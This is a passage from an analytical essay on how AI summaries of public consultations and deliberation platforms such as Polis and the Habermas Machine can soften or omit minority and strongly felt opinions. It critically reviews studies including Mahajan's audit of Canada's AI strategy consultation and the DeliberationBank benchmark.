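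Other studies have found a similar drift in tasks other than summarising. In *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1 rewrote arguments to improve them, and their average sentiment moved slightly towards neutral. The number of sentences that gave no argument fell sharply, and a sentence about sleepless nights would be one of these. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when Google's Gemma model replied to or continued Reddit comments expressing anger, disgust, fear or sadness, much of what it wrote was neutral or even positive. This is weak evidence about summaries, because a calm reply to an angry comment does not misreport the comment.

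Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Essays by people who relied heavily on the model were nearly 70% more likely to take a neutral position. However, participants chose how much to use the model, so those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

The researchers also had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The revisions often removed anecdotes and colloquial phrases but roughly doubled the amount of both positive and negative emotional language. Models can evidently add emotional words while removing the details that made a view forceful, so an official who judged a summary by its emotional vocabulary could easily be misled.

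### The pull of official language

A model that works on public comments usually also reads the proposed rule, which consists of section numbers, defined terms and legal formulas. Spangher and colleagues suggest that such text makes a model write more like the lawyers and agency staff who produce similar documents.

They arrived at this idea by having models write comments. For each of the 558 test dockets in DOCKET, the researchers had several models comment on the proposed rule, divided the results into separate claims, and compared them with the claims people had made. The differences were large for GPT-5-mini:

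| Kind of claim | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for changes to the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Opposes the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Argues about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argues from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argues from personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

GPT-5-mini opposed proposals about a sixth as often as people did and argued from experience about a seventh as often. The benchmark question is how a proposed rule should change. That wording invites amendments, which may explain part of the gap in opposition but not why the model turned to procedure so often. The model also has no personal experience, so it could offer any only by inventing it.

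Spangher and colleagues told the models to write as particular kinds of commenter, such as a labour union. The models took different positions but largely kept the same procedural and economic arguments. The researchers think this result fits their explanation, but they did not test the explanation directly. They could have done so by giving a model the same proposal in plain English and checking whether its arguments changed.

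The researchers infer that the result also applies to summaries, although the models in the benchmark did not summarise anything. They argue that a tool that always chose the procedural reading of 100,000 comments would give an agency "what the median lawyer would have said".

One of their results gives a reason for doubt. When they let GPT-5 draw on facts and sources from comments in other dockets, the share of its claims that people had also made rose from 18.1% to 24.7%. That was a bigger improvement than any persona produced, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked information more than instructions. A summariser is given the comments, so it can read that a shopkeeper fears closure instead of having to guess.

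In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, the linguist Serge Sharoff (2026) describes how specialised language packs whole clauses into strings of nouns. "How quickly cracks grow in glass" becomes "glass crack growth rate", which is convenient in an equation but no longer shows how the parts are related. In the same way, a model could turn "this fee would close my shop" into "small business viability concerns". That summary leaves out the owner, the fee and her certainty that she would have to close. Because the topic is still correct, an official would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

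### The case for neutral rewriting

Sharoff nevertheless thinks that models can help by turning emotional or personal stories into structured arguments. He argues that public institutions tend to favour formal reasoning and may disregard people who do not write in the expected way. A model could explain the point of a story in terms that officials recognise, making "the emotional force of lived experience legible". On this view, losing some of the feeling is acceptable if nobody would otherwise act on the comment.

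This argument is partly persuasive in US rulemaking, where agencies must answer significant points but can ignore distress. A model could rewrite the shopkeeper's letter as "The fee is more than the shop earned last winter. The owner expects to close by spring and asks for an exemption for shops with fewer than five staff." This version omits her sleepless nights, but the official can see what she would lose and what would prevent it. It is more useful than "small business viability concerns" and, for an official with 500 other letters to read, possibly more useful than the original.

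Rewriting could also keep an agency from discarding some comments. For example, a farmer could use a model to remove the swearing from an account of his losses so that it complies with the EPA's rule against profanity. The higher ratings for AI-assisted comments in Arsenault and Kreps's experiment also fit Sharoff's view that conventional wording helps people be heard. However, the reviewers in that experiment were not deciding on a real rule, and Sharoff argues for rewriting stories but does not test the argument.

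Much depends on who does the rewriting. A commenter who uses a model to rewrite her comment before submitting it can read the draft and restore anything important it left out. If an agency's software rewrites the comment afterwards, she will probably never see the result. Sharoff mainly wants to help people take part, so his case is stronger for a drafting assistant than for a summary written for an official.

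What the model keeps also matters. In *CLEAR*, rewriting greatly reduced the number of premises, the statements that give reasons for a conclusion. Some of the drop came from merging sentences, but a model that cuts reasons as well as feelings removes what an official needs for a structured argument. For example, the shopkeeper's winter earnings are a premise for her exemption request, and a summary that leaves them out presents the request as just a preference.

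Some comments contain no argument. Someone may write only, "Please don't do this, I couldn't bear it." The model can report the plea, leave it out, or supply a reason the writer never gave. An invented reason would read best in a list of arguments, even though it would be false.

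## Which opinions a summary leaves out

A summary can also drop an opinion altogether. Reading several thousand comments to check for this takes too long, so researchers have started using software to compare each comment with the summary and flag those that don't resemble anything in it. Canada made this check possible for one national consultation by publishing both the responses and its official summary.

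### Canada's consultation on AI

In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal ministry, asked the public what should go into a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organisations sent over 64,600 answers to 26 questions on eight subjects. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) summarises the answers on each subject in a few short paragraphs.

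In the six-sentence section on education and skills, ISED reported that respondents wanted digital literacy for everyone and AI education at every level of schooling. The last sentence lists their concerns about job losses, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency". The section on safe AI and public trust, also six sentences long, begins with transparency and accountability and ends less mildly, with "Many expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI, demanding strict regulation".

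Four language models read the submissions and identified common themes. They were Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. Human reviewers then checked and refined the results, and ISED credited them with ensuring "comprehensive representation of all perspectives".

In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) tested that claim by comparing the six sentences on each of these two subjects with the 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust. Mahajan counts 5,253 respondents, but 2,392 people wrote about both subjects, so the responses came from 2,861 people.

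A person could answer up to three questions on a subject, and Mahajan joined those answers into one text. The audit left out responses in French, near-copies, off-topic responses and anything shorter than five words. Most of the short ones may have been unfinished forms. But "Ban it all" takes a clear position in three words, and the audit could not show whether the summary reflected people who wrote like that.

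### How the coverage score works

Mahajan used an embedding model to turn every response and every summary sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers. The coverage of person *i* is

*c*(*i*) = max<sub>*j*</sub> cos(*e*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the embedding of the person's response and *s*<sub>*j*</sub> that of the *j*th sentence in the summary. The cosine, cos, measures how similar two embeddings are. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The formula compares the response with all six sentences and keeps the highest result.

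Suppose a father writes that schools should keep AI out of the classroom, and his response has similarities of 0.31, 0.55, 0.28, 0.40, 0.44 and 0.37 with the summary's six sentences. His coverage is the highest of these, 0.55. That score may well come from the sentence calling for AI education in schools, which is close to the opposite of what he wants. Embeddings tend to place texts on the same subject close together even when they take different sides, so a high score does not prove the summary reported his opinion. A low score is more informative, because it means no sentence came close even in subject.

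### Six sentences against six random responses

The official summaries' average coverage was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. For comparison, Mahajan replaced the official sentences with six randomly chosen responses, recalculated everyone's coverage, and repeated this 2,000 times. The random responses averaged 0.565 for education and 0.579 for trust, so the official summaries scored 9.1% and 8.0% lower.

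This result is less damning to the ministry than it sounds, because six responses picked at random have an advantage unrelated to fairness. An embedding reflects wording and format as well as opinions, and members of the public write alike. They say "I", complain, and run several points together, while the ministry wrote tidy sentences about "risk-based certification standards". A random response can also be much longer than a summary sentence and cover three questions at once.

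Mahajan's methods address this problem by rewriting the official summary to remove differences in style and scoring it again, but the main text doesn't report the result. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the 9.1% and 8.0% comes from missing opinions and how much from the official summary's style.

The gaps are also less certain than Mahajan reports. The random draws had standard deviations of 0.024 and 0.022, so each official summary scored about 2.1 standard deviations below the average draw. If the draws followed a normal distribution, about 2% of them would score that low, but Mahajan gives a probability below 0.1%.

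The paper's result is weaker on another measure, the Wasserstein-2 distance. This measure treats the responses as points and calculates the minimum distance they would have to move to match the six sentences. For education, the distance was 0.706 with the official summary and 0.671 with random responses, a difference of 1.6 standard deviations. For trust, the distances were 0.684 and 0.665, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is well within the ordinary range of random draws.

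### Why about 16% fall below the cut-off

Mahajan counts people as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. The cut-off is 0.39 for education, with 421 people (16.9%) below it, and 0.42 for trust, with 422 people (15.3%) below it.

Readers can learn almost nothing about the summaries from these percentages, because 15.9% of values in any normal distribution lie more than one standard deviation below the average. If a better summary raised everybody's score by 0.1, the average would also rise by 0.1, and the same 421 people would still count as excluded. When Mahajan moved the cut-off to half a standard deviation below the average, 31.8% of the education responses fell below it, compared with 30.9% in a normal distribution. At two standard deviations, 1.6% did, compared with 2.3%.

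The cut-off still helps identify who has the lowest scores. If coverage were unrelated to people's opinions, about 16% of every group would fall below the cut-off.

### Which groups had the lowest coverage

Software sorted the education responses into nine clusters and the trust responses into seven. GPT-4o-mini then named each cluster after reading the ten responses nearest its centre. The paper's main text gives these results:

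| Subject | Cluster | Responses | Average coverage | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of Educational Technology Implementation | 173 | 0.325 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in Society | 387 | 0.401 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic Education and Community Engagement | 304 | 0.422 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.576 | 0.7% |
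| Education | AI Integration in Education Systems | 357 | 0.573 | 0.3% |
| Education | Workforce Skills for Digital Economy | 335 | 0.705 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 0.309 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through Transparency and Regulation | 251 | 0.414 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 0.447 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building Trust through Education and Regulation | 584 | 0.556 | 1.7% |
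| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.648 | 0.0% |

The choice of cut-off cannot explain rates of 78.6% and 88.1%. The omission is also visible in the summary itself. People in the education cluster with the worst result worried about data exploitation, companies gaining control of educational technology, and software displacing traditional teaching. None of the summary's six sentences on education mentions companies or pupils' data, so an official who read only that section would not learn that anyone had raised either subject.

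The trust result is similar but less clear-cut. People in the distrust cluster doubted that anyone could hold technology companies accountable, but ISED reported demands for audits, oversight bodies and penalties, which assume that oversight can work.

Mahajan concludes that exclusion is concentrated among people who dissent from AI or criticise it. The clusters with the highest exclusion rates fit that conclusion, but several others don't. Sceptics about AI in education had an exclusion rate of 0.7%. The cluster "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness" had 415 responses, and Mahajan's totals imply that at most ten people in it, or 2.4%, were excluded. Yet half of the people who wanted transparency and regulation fell below the cut-off, although the official summary opens with transparency and ends with strict regulation. They made up 30% of everyone excluded on that subject. Something besides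 dissent must be lowering their scores, and wording and length are the obvious candidates.

The sceptics' good scores may also be misleading. Like the father in the example, the sceptics may have scored well because the summary discusses AI in schools at length, regardless of which side it presents.

A cluster's size also affects whether a summary mentions it. If each sentence in a six-sentence summary represents an equal share of respondents, that share is about 17%. The two clusters with the lowest coverage each made up about 7%, so a fair writer could easily have given neither its own sentence, though a clause would have been possible. The case for unfairness is stronger when the critics are grouped together, because the critique, opposition and scepticism clusters contained 35% of the education responses, but one sentence in six deals with concerns.

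The audit also compared each subject only with its own six sentences. Elsewhere in the same report, ISED wrote that "skepticism runs deep" about scaling up AI companies, and that critics warned of ethical, environmental and social harms. A minister who read the whole report would know that many people objected, but a school official who read only the education section might not know this.

The results for clusters are more dependable than those for individuals. Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, and the same clusters did badly. Each of these models classified between 86% and 91% of participants the same way as the original, as excluded or not. Agreement is this high partly because most people are nowhere near the cut-off. If each model places 16% of people below it, agreement of 86% means that only 57% of the people below one model's cut-off are also below the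 other's. At 91% agreement, the figure is 72%. One model's score is therefore not enough to tell a particular citizen that the summary ignored her.

### Short responses and forceful ones

Mahajan also estimated how the way people wrote affected their coverage, after adjusting for other measured features of the text. The shortest fifth of responses scored 0.039 lower than the rest on education and 0.037 lower on trust, or about a third of a standard deviation. The summary may have served these people worse because a one-line response gives a summariser less to pick up. But the measure itself may also penalise short texts, because their embeddings differ from those of long ones. Comparing short responses with the six random letters would help to separate these explanations. If the penalty is just as large there, it comes from the measure rather than from the ministry's summary.

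Responses that were unusual for their cluster also had lower coverage, and unusualness was the strongest predictor in one of the paper's analyses. This result nearly follows from geometry, because Mahajan measured how unusual a response was by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, using the same embeddings as the coverage score. A point far from its neighbours is usually far from the summary too. Responses that were both short and unusual had higher coverage on education than the two separate effects would predict, but lower coverage on trust, so the combination shows no consistent pattern.

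The analysis of rhetorical register comes closer to measuring intensity. Mahajan counted assertive words such as "must", "essential", "critical" and "absolutely", and hedging words such as "perhaps", "might" and "I think". Responses with more assertive words than the median had coverage scores 0.023 higher on education and 0.025 higher on trust. Hedged responses also had higher coverage, but only by 0.003 on education and 0.014 on trust.

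Mahajan's estimates show that direct language raised coverage, and by more than hedging did. In the discussion, however, Mahajan mistakenly writes that people who use direct rather than hedged language face lower coverage.

Even the estimates are doubtful evidence about forceful writing. The list of assertive words includes "critical", and critical thinking was a main topic in the education responses and appeared in ISED's summary. A calm request to teach critical thinking might therefore count as assertive and match the summary closely because of its topic rather than its force. This can't explain the similar result on trust, although "must" and "requires" are common in discussions of regulation. Mahajan also warns that education, expertise and first language could affect both how people write and how well a summary covers what they say.

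Of the 2,392 people who answered on both subjects, 154 were below the cut-off both times, when chance alone would produce about 54. Mahajan suggests that some citizens may be "structurally invisible" to AI summarisation because of how they write. Another possible explanation is that they expressed the same opinion on both subjects. Someone who rejects AI altogether would presumably say so whether the question was about schools or trust. Because the same people appear in both sets, the results on the second subject confirm those on the first less strongly than results from a separate sample would.

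### Missing ideas and softened ones

A summary might have low coverage because it uses different words for the same ideas, so Mahajan also compared key phrases. Software extracted 2,272 distinct phrases from the education responses and 30 from the official summary. About 77% of the summary's phrases also appeared in the responses, but only 13.2% of the phrases in the responses appeared in the summary. For trust, the figures were 83% and 18.2%. Mahajan calls this imbalance "inconsistent with good-faith compression" and says the ministry's summary uses the public's language but omits most of the public's ideas.

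The arithmetic doesn't support that accusation. If each of the summary's 30 phrases could match only one of the public's 2,272, the share could not exceed 1.3%. It reached 13.2% only because the software matched word stems, so one phrase in the summary could count for several in the responses. Any six-sentence summary of several thousand opinions will leave out most of their phrases, even if a well-meaning person writes it. The 77% is more useful, because it suggests that ISED took most of its vocabulary from the public.

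A smaller part of the analysis covers how strongly the summaries express opinions. GPT-4o-mini compared 40 matched phrases, 20 for each subject, and classified 30 as keeping their meaning and force, nine as softer and one as more abstract. The softened phrases mostly concerned urgency, opposition and risk. The model also compared each of the six sentences in the education summary with the ten responses closest to it. It rated four sentences as milder than those responses, one as faithful and one as reversing their meaning.

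The supposed reversal is ISED's statement that respondents emphasised critical thinking and ethical reasoning over narrow technical training. The respondents whose views came closest to this wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace training focused on AI. ISED's statement looks more like a weakened version of their view than its opposite.

This is rare but limited evidence of weakening in a real government summary. Mahajan checked that GPT-4o-mini gave consistent answers over five runs, but a person might not agree with those answers. On trust, the answers varied too much between runs for Mahajan to use the sentence comparison in the main analysis.

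Weakening is hard to separate from omission. In Mahajan's example, a summary turns the comment that "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". The comment's coverage score would be moderate, but Mahajan regards the change as abstraction, not exclusion, and so treats low coverage as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of exclusion. Someone interested in intensity would see the change differently, because a prediction of destruction has become a concern.

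### How much of the loss came from the models

Mahajan attributes the low coverage to "a structural property of neural summarization", but the evidence cannot show this. ISED used the models' output to draft its report, and people reviewed the work at several stages. Nobody outside the ministry can see what the models proposed, what the reviewers changed, or who decided to leave corporate influence over schools out of the summary. A civil servant working without AI, with a new AI strategy to prepare, might have chosen the same six sentences.

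An unedited draft from the models would help to settle this, and so would a summary of the same responses by people who had not seen the models' work. According to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, ISED required its system to sort at least 90% of responses correctly but did not publish the instructions it gave the models or explain how it judged success.

Brevity may also be normal for this kind of document. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, told BetaKit that such reports are meant to provide "a flavour of what the discussion was". She was not surprised by the level of detail.

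ISED's report also gives no figures for how many people held each view, and the coverage score does not reflect this omission. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, searched the submissions for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. Environmental harms appeared in 27% and productivity in 21%. Because the search only matched keywords, an entry that dismissed worries about privacy would still count towards harms. Even so, people who mentioned harms were clearly not a fringe group, but a reader of the official summary would have to guess that from words like "many".

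Some opinions were probably missing before any software ran. The consultation lasted 30 days, and Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, points out that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* reports that more than 150 individuals and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time and a rewritten survey. Several of them later organised their own consultation. Comparing a summary with the responses cannot reveal the opinions of people who never responded.

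### Testing 18 models without human editors

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Shenzhe Zhu, Shu Yang and colleagues built DeliberationBank, the collection of 3,000 opinions and 4,500 sets of ratings described in the previous section. They had 18 language models summarise the opinions and published scores for the summaries. No human edited the summaries, so any omissions came from the models and the instructions they received.

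The researchers needed to know how well each summary represented each person, but asking people to rate every combination would have cost too much. Instead, they trained a judge, a small language model that outputs numbers instead of text, to predict the rating someone would give a summary, based on the question and that person's opinion. They trained it on 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings, which people gave on a scale from 1 to 5. Each prediction takes about 0.03 seconds, so the judge can compare one summary with a thousand opinions in half a minute.

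The judge converts ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The people who rated summaries also compared pairs of them, and the researchers extended the rating scale to run from −1 to 7 so that it could also fit those comparisons. A rating of *r* becomes (*r* + 1)/8, so a rating of 1 is 0.25, a rating of 5 is 0.75, and one rating point is worth 0.125.

### Two ways to define a minority

Zhu and colleagues asked 1,000 new participants whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative effect on the US economy and society, and another 1,000 how AI had changed people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. The researchers counted those who answered "yes" as the minority and put those who answered "no" or "I'm not sure" in the other group.

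This definition relies on people's beliefs about how common their opinions are, and those beliefs may be wrong. Someone surrounded by supporters of tariffs may think her opposition is unusual when half the country agrees with her. The latest version of the paper therefore adds a second definition, under which a minority opinion is one that few other participants share. The minorities identified by the two definitions overlapped by less than 10%.

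In the test with self-identified minorities, the judge gave the minority lower scores for how well the summary represented them with every model and on both questions. Dividing participants at random produced almost no difference:

| Groups compared | Gap on the 0–1 scale | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Minority and others, tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| Minority and others, AI in people's lives | About 0.02 | About 0.16 |
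| Minority and others, across ten questions | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Random groups | 0.001–0.002 | 0.01–0.02 |

The largest gap, on tariffs, is substantial. If people in the majority would typically rate a summary 4 out of 5, people in the minority would give it about 3.4. This gap is slightly larger than the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models, which was 0.072. The gap on AI is much smaller, at a sixth of a rating point, and few individuals would notice it. Zhu and colleagues think the gap was larger on tariffs because fewer people identified as a minority on that topic, which made them easier for a model to overlook.

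### How far to trust the judge

The judge's predictions had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, and about 0.50 for ratings of how well a summary represented their opinion. A correlation of 0.50 means the judge accounts for about a quarter of the variation in those ratings, so it is often wrong about a particular person. The best general-purpose language model in the main test averaged about 0.20, although GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representation after seeing five worked examples.

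An unreliable judge can still measure the average of a large group if its errors are random, because they mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions. The results for random groups confirm that chance produces only tiny gaps in this data.

Even if the judge's errors cancel out overall, its predictions can be misleading if it makes a different kind of mistake for minorities. For example, it might have learned that people with unusual opinions tend to give low ratings, and so predict low ratings for them even when a summary reports their views well. Testing the judge on random groups would not reveal this, because each group contains roughly the same mixture of people. A better check would be to ask people in the minority to rate the summaries and compare their ratings with the judge's predictions.

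The real gap could also be larger. When a model trained to minimise its errors has only weak evidence, it tends to make predictions close to the average, which would shrink the predicted difference between any two groups. The published figures are not enough to determine whether this effect outweighs a possible bias against unusual opinions.

Tariffs and AI in people's lives were among the ten questions used to train the judge. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlation with people's ratings of how well a summary represented them fell to 0.20. An agency that used the same judge on comments about a new pesticide rule should expect a correlation closer to 0.20.

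Zhu and colleagues asked the models for "an overall summary of the comments", told them to use percentages instead of absolute numbers, and never mentioned minority views. The gaps therefore show what these models left out by default, not how much a model would omit if asked to include uncommon opinions. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The models' summaries scored better overall as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, and the scores then levelled off, with no decline up to 300. That is mildly reassuring, but a large US docket can contain a hundred times as many comments, and the average could stay stable even if scores fell for the few people whose opinions are rare.

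### Whether the order of comments matters

If a model gave more weight to comments near the start of its input, its summary could leave people out simply because they wrote late. An early version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues listed sensitivity to the order of comments among its findings, but its detailed analysis covered the number of opinions, the topic, the type of question and the size of the model. In an appendix to the latest version, the researchers report that they tested order and found no effect.

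*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, published in September 2026, still cites the work as evidence that summaries depend on the order of the input, although a later test corrected that claim. The later test is the better guide, at least for these models and for collections of this size. The finding about minorities appears in both versions.

### Minorities who write hesitantly

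DeliberationBank suggests that hesitant opinions are more at risk of being left out than angry ones, although summaries often tone down anger. People who thought their opinion was unusual often wrote hesitantly, so a summary can lose their view.

Some people write hesitantly because they have no strong preference. Leaving them out does little harm to an official's sense of how strongly people feel, though it distorts the count of opinions. Others care a great deal but expect disagreement. A factory worker who thinks everyone around him supports the tariffs might write, "I may be wrong, but I think this could close the plant where I work." He has a lot to lose, but a model that selects clear, confident statements could easily leave his comment out.

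Hedged responses scored slightly higher in the Canadian results, so those results don't show a general penalty for hedging. But Mahajan counted hedging words across all responses and did not test them separately among people with rare opinions. Neither study measured how much people cared about the outcome. Mahajan had only the text, and Zhu and colleagues asked people whether their opinions were unusual but not how important the issue was to them.

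Leaving out hesitant commenters could change the average from opposition to support. Suppose that among the hundred commenters from the first section, whose mean score was −0.2, twenty of the forty strong opponents wrote forcefully and twenty wrote hesitantly, although all forty cared equally. A summary that reflected everyone except the hesitant opponents would describe sixty people at +1 and twenty at −2, for a mean of +0.25. It would accurately tell the official how strongly those twenty opposed the proposal, but would leave out the other twenty who felt the same way.

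## How deliberation platforms combine opinions

A deliberation platform's questions and its rule for combining the answers affect what an official learns about how strongly people feel. The answers may be votes, rankings or ratings, and some platforms use a language model to predict them.

### Votes on short statements

Polis, open-source software from 2012, is one of the best-known platforms. An organiser starts a conversation with a set of short statements, and participants vote agree, disagree or pass on each one. They can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone. Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations in *It Takes Three to Converse*. Organisers typically began with 23 statements, and a typical participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes.

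The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike lie close together, then divides the map into two to five groups. According to *Opinion Groups*, a page from The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, the groups reveal common ground and help participants see where they stand.

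A vote shows which side someone takes but not how strongly. A shopkeeper who would have to close because of a licence fee and a customer who finds the fee slightly unfair both click "disagree". If they vote the same way on everything else, they appear at the same point on the map. The third button, "Pass / Unsure", combines people who do not care with people who care a great deal but cannot decide.

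Polis's analysis also tends to leave out people who come to vote on one issue. The software generally ignores anyone with fewer than seven votes when it forms groups, and at least a quarter of participants cast six or fewer in their first session. Some of them probably just got bored, but a shopkeeper who votes only on the three statements about the fee would be left out too.

Gelauff found that people took about 10% longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority. This was the one sign of anything beyond the direction of a vote, but the brief hesitation could mean doubt as easily as conviction, and the grouping does not use vote timing.

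### Agreement across groups

To find common ground, Polis scores each statement by how likely members of every group are to agree with it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. If *A*<sub>*g*</sub> people in group *g* agree with a statement and *N*<sub>*g*</sub> people in that group vote on it, the estimated probability of agreement is

*P*<sub>*g*</sub> = (*A*<sub>*g*</sub> + 1) / (*N*<sub>*g*</sub> + 2)

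The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone votes. The software multiplies all the groups' probabilities to get the statement's score.

Suppose the hundred commenters from the first section use Polis, and the software puts the 60 supporters and 40 opponents in separate groups:

| Statement | Supporters who agree | Opponents who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The agency should adopt the rule." | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 61/62 × 1/42 = 0.02 |
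| "The agency should exempt small shops." | 30 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 31/62 × 29/42 = 0.35 |

Fewer people agree with the exemption, 58 compared with 60, but its score is about 15 times as high because both groups give it some support. This scoring keeps the opponents from simply being outvoted. But the scores would be the same if all 40 opponents objected only mildly. The exemption would also still rank as the better common ground even if the 12 people who rejected it included those who most want the agency to drop the rule.

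The formula can give a small group considerable influence. According to a transcript on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive, Polis's designer chose to keep small groups visible, so that five people would still appear as a circle beside a group of tens of thousands. The 1 and 2 added in the formula reduce the influence of very small groups. A group of five who all disagree with a statement multiplies its score by 1/7, or 0.14, while a group of 40 who all disagree multiplies it by 0.02.

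But people get this protection only if the software puts them in a group of their own. If five desperate shopkeepers vote like the other opponents on most statements, the software may put them all in one group of 40. If the other 35 then accept a compromise and all five shopkeepers reject it, the group's probability of agreement is still 36/42, or 0.86.

The number of groups also depends partly on the software. Of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 85 had two. Gelauff recalculated the number from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different result in 42, usually a higher one. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so earlier votes can affect the final grouping. Gelauff does not consider either result more correct, but a different grouping can change which statement scores highest.

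### Which statements people see

Votes can reveal some intensity if a conversation includes statements of different strengths. Someone who agrees with both "I'd rather keep the current fee" and "The new fee would close my shop" has more at stake than someone who agrees only with the first. This works only if somebody writes the stronger statement, the organiser allows it, and enough people see it.

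Gelauff could classify 112 conversations by how many of the available statements people answered. In those conversations, organisers rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted. Rejected statements had drawn more passes than comparable ones, but not significantly more disagreement. Many were presumably off topic or badly written. A statement about the writer's own shop might also draw passes, because most voters do not own a shop.

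In conversations that kept admitting new statements, the typical participant voted on only 15% of those available, so it matters which ones the software shows. Small and the other creators of Polis wrote in 2021 that it favours statements that are new, help build consensus or help place people on the map. Gelauff found the formula in the source code. The probability of showing a statement is proportional to

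[(1 − *p*)(*E* + 1)*a*(1 + 8 × 2<sup>−*S*/5</sup>)]<sup>2</sup>

Here *p* is the share of responses that are passes and *a* is the share that agree, both adjusted as before by adding 1 to the count and 2 to the total. *S* is the number of responses, and *E* is larger for statements that divide the groups.

Suppose two statements have the same *E* and 20 people respond to each. For "The new fee would close my shop", 2 agree, 4 disagree and 14 pass. For "Small businesses matter to this town", 16 agree, 2 disagree and 2 pass. The formula makes the second statement about 237 times as likely to appear next, so few people would see the first, which shows what someone stands to lose. A divisive statement has a higher *E*, which makes it more likely to appear, but a statement that most people pass on may not be divisive.

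This formula has been in use since 2018, except between March 2025 and July 2026, when a bug gave every statement the same chance of reaching voters. Unpopular statements therefore had a better chance than they do under the formula.

### Language-model summaries of Polis results

A finished conversation can contain thousands of statements, and someone has to explain the results. In 2023, Small and colleagues considered using language models to moderate and summarise Polis conversations, as Gelauff notes. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has since developed Sensemaker, which uses a language model to summarise large online conversations. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) quotes Polis's founder, Colin Megill, who told Jigsaw that reporting had always been a bottleneck because the results are so dense.

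A model that summarises Polis results has an advantage over one that summarises a docket, because it can use vote counts. It can write that 31 of 100 people agreed with a statement instead of guessing whether to write "some" or "many". That should make errors about proportions less common, although the figures describe only those who saw the statement.

Votes are less helpful for conveying strength. Suppose 31 people agree with "This fee would be a disaster for small shops". Reporting that 31 people expect a disaster probably exaggerates their opinion, since some may have found the wording too strong but still closer to their view than "disagree". "31 people have concerns about small shops" is probably too weak, and the votes don't show which summary is more accurate.

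### The Habermas Machine

Participants in an experiment with the Habermas Machine, a system built largely at Google DeepMind, wrote a paragraph instead of clicking a button. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. The system used two versions of Chinchilla, a language model that was already dated when the study appeared. It worked in five steps:

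1. Each person privately wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafted possible group statements. The other predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule chose a winner. The system repeated this process to produce several statements.
3. The participants ranked those statements, and the same rule chose the group's statement.
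4. Each person wrote a critique, and the system drafted new statements using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques.
5. The participants ranked the new statements and chose between the old winner and the new one.

People could express strong feeling in their opinions and critiques. They also rated how strongly they endorsed each statement. The researchers used the ratings to help evaluate the system, but the ratings did not affect which statement won because the voting rule used only rankings.

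In one experiment, one member of each of 75 groups was given some training and promised a bonus to write statements that competed with the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The human writers were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, but they were still endorsed more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found no significant difference between the human and machine statements in whether they included the minority's view.

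### What happened to dissenters

Tessler and colleagues measured how far each statement leaned towards the minority in its group. They used embeddings to place every text on a line running from disagreement to agreement with the proposal. If the minority's opinions averaged *m* on this line and the majority's *M*, they modelled the statement's position as

*w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *M*

and estimated the weight *w*. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, exactly in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 after the critiques. Writing a critique therefore seems to have given dissenters about a quarter more influence than their numbers alone would. This is encouraging for people with strong objections, who have the most reason to write a forceful critique.

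The weights are averages over many groups, and they do not separate minorities who cared a great deal from those who did not. Positions on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. A statement could move towards the minority by adding one of its arguments and still leave out how much was at stake.

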